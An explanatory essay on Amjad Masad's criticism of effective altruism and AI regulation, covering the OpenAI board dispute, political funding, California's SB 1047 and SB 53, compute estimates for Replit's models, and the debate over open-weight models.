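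Sutskever and Murati had seen Altman work up close, and their complaints don't depend on any view about extinction, but safety was still relevant. According to the summary of the New Yorker investigation, board members discovered that Altman had told them safety panels had approved features of GPT-4 when they had not. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley testified she doubted the board's oversight was meaningful when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". A director who thinks AI could be catastrophic will presumably forgive a misleading chief executive less easily than one who thinks it is ordinary software. Effective altruism may have influenced the decision in this way even if nobody planned a coup.

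If it was a coup, it failed. More than 95% of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all lost their board seats. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial that she learned in late 2024 that the company was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and the team working on keeping advanced AI under human control.

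### The money on each side

The record supports the last step in Masad's account, in which billionaires' money reaches Washington. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a board seat as part of the arrangement. Two years later it gave $55 million to set up a centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, where Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, went to work. In October 2023 Politico reported that it was also funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. This buys real influence at little cost, because a few dozen fellows can affect many draft bills when most offices have nobody who understands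 the subject.

Technology companies also spent money in Washington. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, though this covered many subjects besides AI. Investors and companies then began to spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman were among the backers who launched Leading the Future, a political group that opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Early in 2026 Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safety rules.

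Leading the Future and Meta together had $190 million, nine and a half times Anthropic's gift. The ratio is only a rough guide, because Public First Action had other donors and funding a university centre brings a different kind of influence from funding campaign adverts. But it weakens the idea that a rich movement was pushing around a defenceless industry. That idea was easier to believe when Masad gave his interview, a year before Leading the Future existed.

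By September 2026 the Trump administration was publicly attacking effective altruism. Nolan and Forlini report that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military. President Trump rejected an international slowdown of AI. Nolan and Forlini also cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Very few of those people can be effective altruists, and attacking the movement is unlikely to change their minds, whatever persuaded them.

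Anthropic is hard to put on either side because it sells some of the most powerful AI, pays for campaigns to regulate AI, and has many people from the network Masad describes. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) wants humanists to take over the lead from effective altruists because effective altruists are too close to the companies and too open to handing the future to AI, which is nearly the opposite of Masad's reason. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Torres expects the company's stock market listing to bring effective altruism billions of dollars. If even a small share of that were spent on AI policy, it could exceed what Silicon Valley's investors have put into elections so far.

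## Why did he oppose SB 1047 and support open models?

Masad told Carlson that SB 1047 would hurt startups and give China an advantage, and that big companies use rules like these to keep competitors out. He also objected to the surveillance of computing, and he thinks the government is the most likely to abuse AI. Some of these objections apply to the bill much more than others.

### What the bill required

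Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to very few models. According to the late version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. A company that fine-tuned one of these models (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

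SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included equal damage done by an AI system acting with little human oversight, if the same act would have been a crime for a person. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count.

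Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety plan, with trade secrets blacked out. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. From 2026, an outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had complied. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

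If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, and up to 30% for later violations. For a $100 million model, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### The amendments, the veto and SB 53

Masad was criticising an earlier, tougher version of the bill. Two weeks after Carlson published the interview, legislators dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new state regulator (Fortune, 2024). They kept a nine-member board to approve thresholds and audit rules. They also removed the criminal penalty for lying to the state about compliance, and asked developers for "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, though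 it still worried about overly broad enforcement. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked Wiener for the changes but still saw substantial problems with the bill's structure.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security".

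Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as Masad wanted, but for nearly the opposite reason. Masad thought the bill would burden small companies, while Newsom complained that it ignored small models. A law based on Newsom's reasoning could reach many more startups than SB 1047 would have. Newsom also said he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve".

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Wiener also wrote. According to a California State Assembly analysis, its main duties fall on developers that use an extraordinary amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't set a standard they have to meet. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or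 doing over $1 billion of damage. SB 53 has no shutdown duty and no compulsory audits. Replit's revenue may well pass $500 million this year, but that would matter only if it also trained models above the computing threshold.

### Would it have hurt startups?

Wiener had answered the claim about startups a month before the interview, in reply to Y Combinator, an incubator that invests in very young companies, and Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of Replit. Both firms had been campaigning against the bill. In an open letter to them, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the bill did not cover startups, because only large labs spend $100 million on training a model.

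Replit is a good test of this because it has trained its own models, including a small code-completion model it released in 2023. A standard estimate of the number of operations needed to train such a model is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

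Replit gives the model's size as 2.7 billion parameters. It trained on 175 billion tokens three times over, or 525 billion in all. So the training took about

6 × (2.7 × 10^9) × (5.25 × 10^11) ≈ 8.5 × 10^21 operations.

The bill's threshold was about 12,000 times higher. An estimate based on the hardware gives a similar figure. According to slides by Catasta (2023), then Replit's head of AI, the training took about three days on 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At full speed, those chips could have done about 2 × 10^22 operations, and training runs often reach around 40% of the maximum. At the same pace, the same chips would have needed nearly a century to reach 10^26 operations. Even at $5 per chip per hour, a generous assumption, the run cost less than $100,000, or under a thousandth of the bill's $100 million cost threshold.

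Replit released a second code model later that year. With about 3 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, it took roughly 1.8 × 10^22 operations to train, still less than 1/5,000 of the bill's compute threshold.

Wiener was therefore right about companies like Replit, but a few AI startups do raise enough money to train models of the size he had in mind. He was also too reassuring about liability. He told startups in his letter that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed, but even the softened text allowed penalties for much smaller harms or for an imminent threat. It also let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

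The better argument is that the bill could have hurt startups indirectly. Most of them build on models that larger companies train, and some of those models are free to download. If the law had discouraged Meta from releasing its next free model, startups would have had fewer to choose from. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, warned that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and make them rely more on closed ones. Siddhartha Jain, a scientist at Nvidia, made the same point in a comment under the *Open Letter* that asked Newsom to veto the bill.

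Wiener replied to this argument too, writing that the shutdown duty was never meant for copies outside the developer's control and that he had amended the bill to make this clear. The late text of the bill supports his account. But there were other worries. A developer's safety plan also had to explain how its tests accounted for changes other people might make later, including the removal of safeguards. And the developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a modified copy would cause critical harm. That duty is much harder to meet for a company that publishes a model's weights, because it cannot watch for misuse or cut off a customer, as a company that sells access to a closed model can.

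That is a reasonable thing to ask if the danger is real, but it would probably have discouraged some releases. The effect would not have been immediate, because the bill would have applied to later, larger models. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1, came out nine days before the interview and took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under the threshold. Within a few years, Replit would probably have had fewer open models to choose from, and perhaps paid higher prices to closed suppliers that had less competition.

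Masad's point about China also depends mostly on open models. Wiener noted that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so a company that wanted Californian customers could not have avoided the bill by moving to Texas or Shanghai. But California could have done little about a Chinese lab that put its weights online. If American companies had stopped releasing large open models, American startups would have had good reason to use Chinese ones.

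Many of them now do so anyway. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which Replit offers to its customers, nearly matched the best closed models when it was released in July 2026. The State of AI reports that, by some counts, Chinese open models handle nearly half of the business traffic on services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to many models. SB 1047 could have made China's position even stronger, but vetoing it did not keep American companies ahead in open models.

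### Who was capturing whom?

Regulatory capture happens when an interested group shapes rules to serve itself, often by keeping out competitors. Masad was associated with the regulatory capture argument against AI rules before SB 1047 existed. The Sun Journal reported that in late 2023 he signed a letter from Andreessen Horowitz to President Biden objecting to Biden's executive order on AI. Other critics of the order said that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were welcoming regulation to stop newer companies from catching up with them. Andreessen Horowitz argued in a Wall Street Journal op-ed that the true purpose of such rules was to suppress open-source innovation.

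The suspicion was fair in 2023. Altman had told Congress that he wanted regulation, and Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, supported having an independent government body license AI, which would suit companies with large legal departments.

It fits SB 1047 badly. Google and Meta both wrote to legislators against the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI also opposed it (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it, and Anthropic gave the amended version lukewarm approval. Companies can oppose a law and still benefit from it later, because they can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than their rivals can. But a developer covered by SB 1047 would have spent more than $100 million on training a model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one. A $1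 million audit would have added less than 1% to the training cost or less than 10% to the fine-tuning cost.

Masad also raised a different kind of capture, in which the people who wrote the bill stood to profit from it. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for testing the safety of AI models. Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill was before the legislature. The same week, Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology and politics, reported that Hendrycks could make money from a market his bill would create.

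Hendrycks answered that the bill called for audits like those of the accounting firm PwC, to check whether a company had done what it said, not whether its tests were good enough. He said Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires replied that an auditor would still need test results, which Gray Swan's tools could supply. It also corrected its article, which had wrongly said that the new state agency would choose the auditors.

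On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on SB 1047 and would never be a compliance auditor. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, mentions both the criticism and Hendrycks's promise to divest.

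Masad repeated the allegation, with a hedge, in an interview that Carlson published a week after that statement. They may have recorded it before Hendrycks gave up his stake, but the allegation was out of date for anyone who watched in August.

Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest while he owned part of a company that sold ways to test AI models, because the bill would have made large developers test theirs more carefully. Giving up the stake was the right remedy. The conflict has little bearing on whether the bill was good, just as Replit's interest in cheap models doesn't make Masad wrong to oppose it.

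Masad told Carlson that the bill required certification, which was at best imprecise. The auditor would have reported once a year on whether the developer was following the rules, and nobody would have had to approve a model before its release. Wiener had stressed that developers would not need permission or a licence from the government. The confusion was fairly common, and one signatory of the veto letter also objected to "third party model certification". This confusion may come from the July version of the bill, which required developers to certify their own compliance under penalty of perjury.

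### Surveillance and the state

Masad has a stronger case on surveillance. SB 1047 would have required the owners of very large computing clusters to check any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. They would have had to record the customer's identity, payment method and purpose, along with internet addresses and the time of each login. They would also have had to keep these records for seven years, show them to the Attorney General on request, and be able to shut down whatever the customer was running.

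The rule would have affected very few customers. It covered clusters able to do at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Even a cluster of that size would need about 12 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. Programmers renting a few chips were far below that scale. Masad could fairly reply that a state with a system for watching large customers may later use it to watch smaller ones. But the bill itself set the $100 million minimum, so lowering it would have taken a new law.

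He is also right that SB 1047 would have done almost nothing about abuse by the government. The bill imposed duties on a "person", which it defined to include companies and other private organisations but no government body. Its requirements also did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract. If you think the state is more likely to misuse AI than a company is to lose control of it, the bill regulated the wrong party.

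But that is a reason to pass another law as well. The bill would have given California safety plans, audit reports and some customer records, none of which would be much help to an official who wants to use AI against citizens. Open models don't solve the problem either. They stop a government from controlling access to AI through a few companies, which is valuable, but a government can download them too, and it can usually afford far more chips to run them than its critics can.

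### Masad's case for open models

Masad has a long record of giving software away. His first browser tool for programmers was open source, and Replit released the weights of both its 2023 code models. Replit wrote of the second model, "We believe in open source language models". Its reason was that anyone can adapt them to a particular use without strict limits on selling the result.

He and his company, Replit, have signed public letters supporting this position, but neither is among the 228 signatories of the best-known letter against SB 1047, the *Open Letter* to Newsom. Y Combinator organised a separate letter from AI startups in June 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). Replit had been through Y Combinator's programme, but that doesn't establish that it signed.

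In July 2026, while the Trump administration was considering limits on advanced Chinese open models, Replit and 24 other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open weights let a business build on advanced AI without paying top prices for every task or getting stuck with one supplier. They also argued that outside researchers can find faults in a model only if they can examine it. Google and OpenAI soon added their names, but Anthropic had not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Under the capture theory, Google and OpenAI should have stayed away, since both sell mostly closed models.

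The main safety objection to open models is that nobody can take one back after its release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, warned that once such a model is out "you have no real recourse to pull it back anymore", a remark that a16z quoted to argue against it. Safeguards don't help much, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards by training the model further. In 2023 researchers did this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

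Replit and the other signatories of the 2026 letter accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them. They reply that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models that are just as good. This argument holds up fairly well for computer security, where a defender can use a model to find a hole and fix it before anyone exploits it. It holds up much less well for biological weapons, because a model might help someone design a virus in weeks, while developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes far longer.

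The State of AI pointed out that the signatories didn't say what tests a model should pass before release. Masad's approach has been to wait for evidence of serious danger before asking for more spending on safety. That can work for a closed model, because the company can restrict it when the evidence appears, but thousands of people may have already downloaded an open model before the first clear evidence appears.
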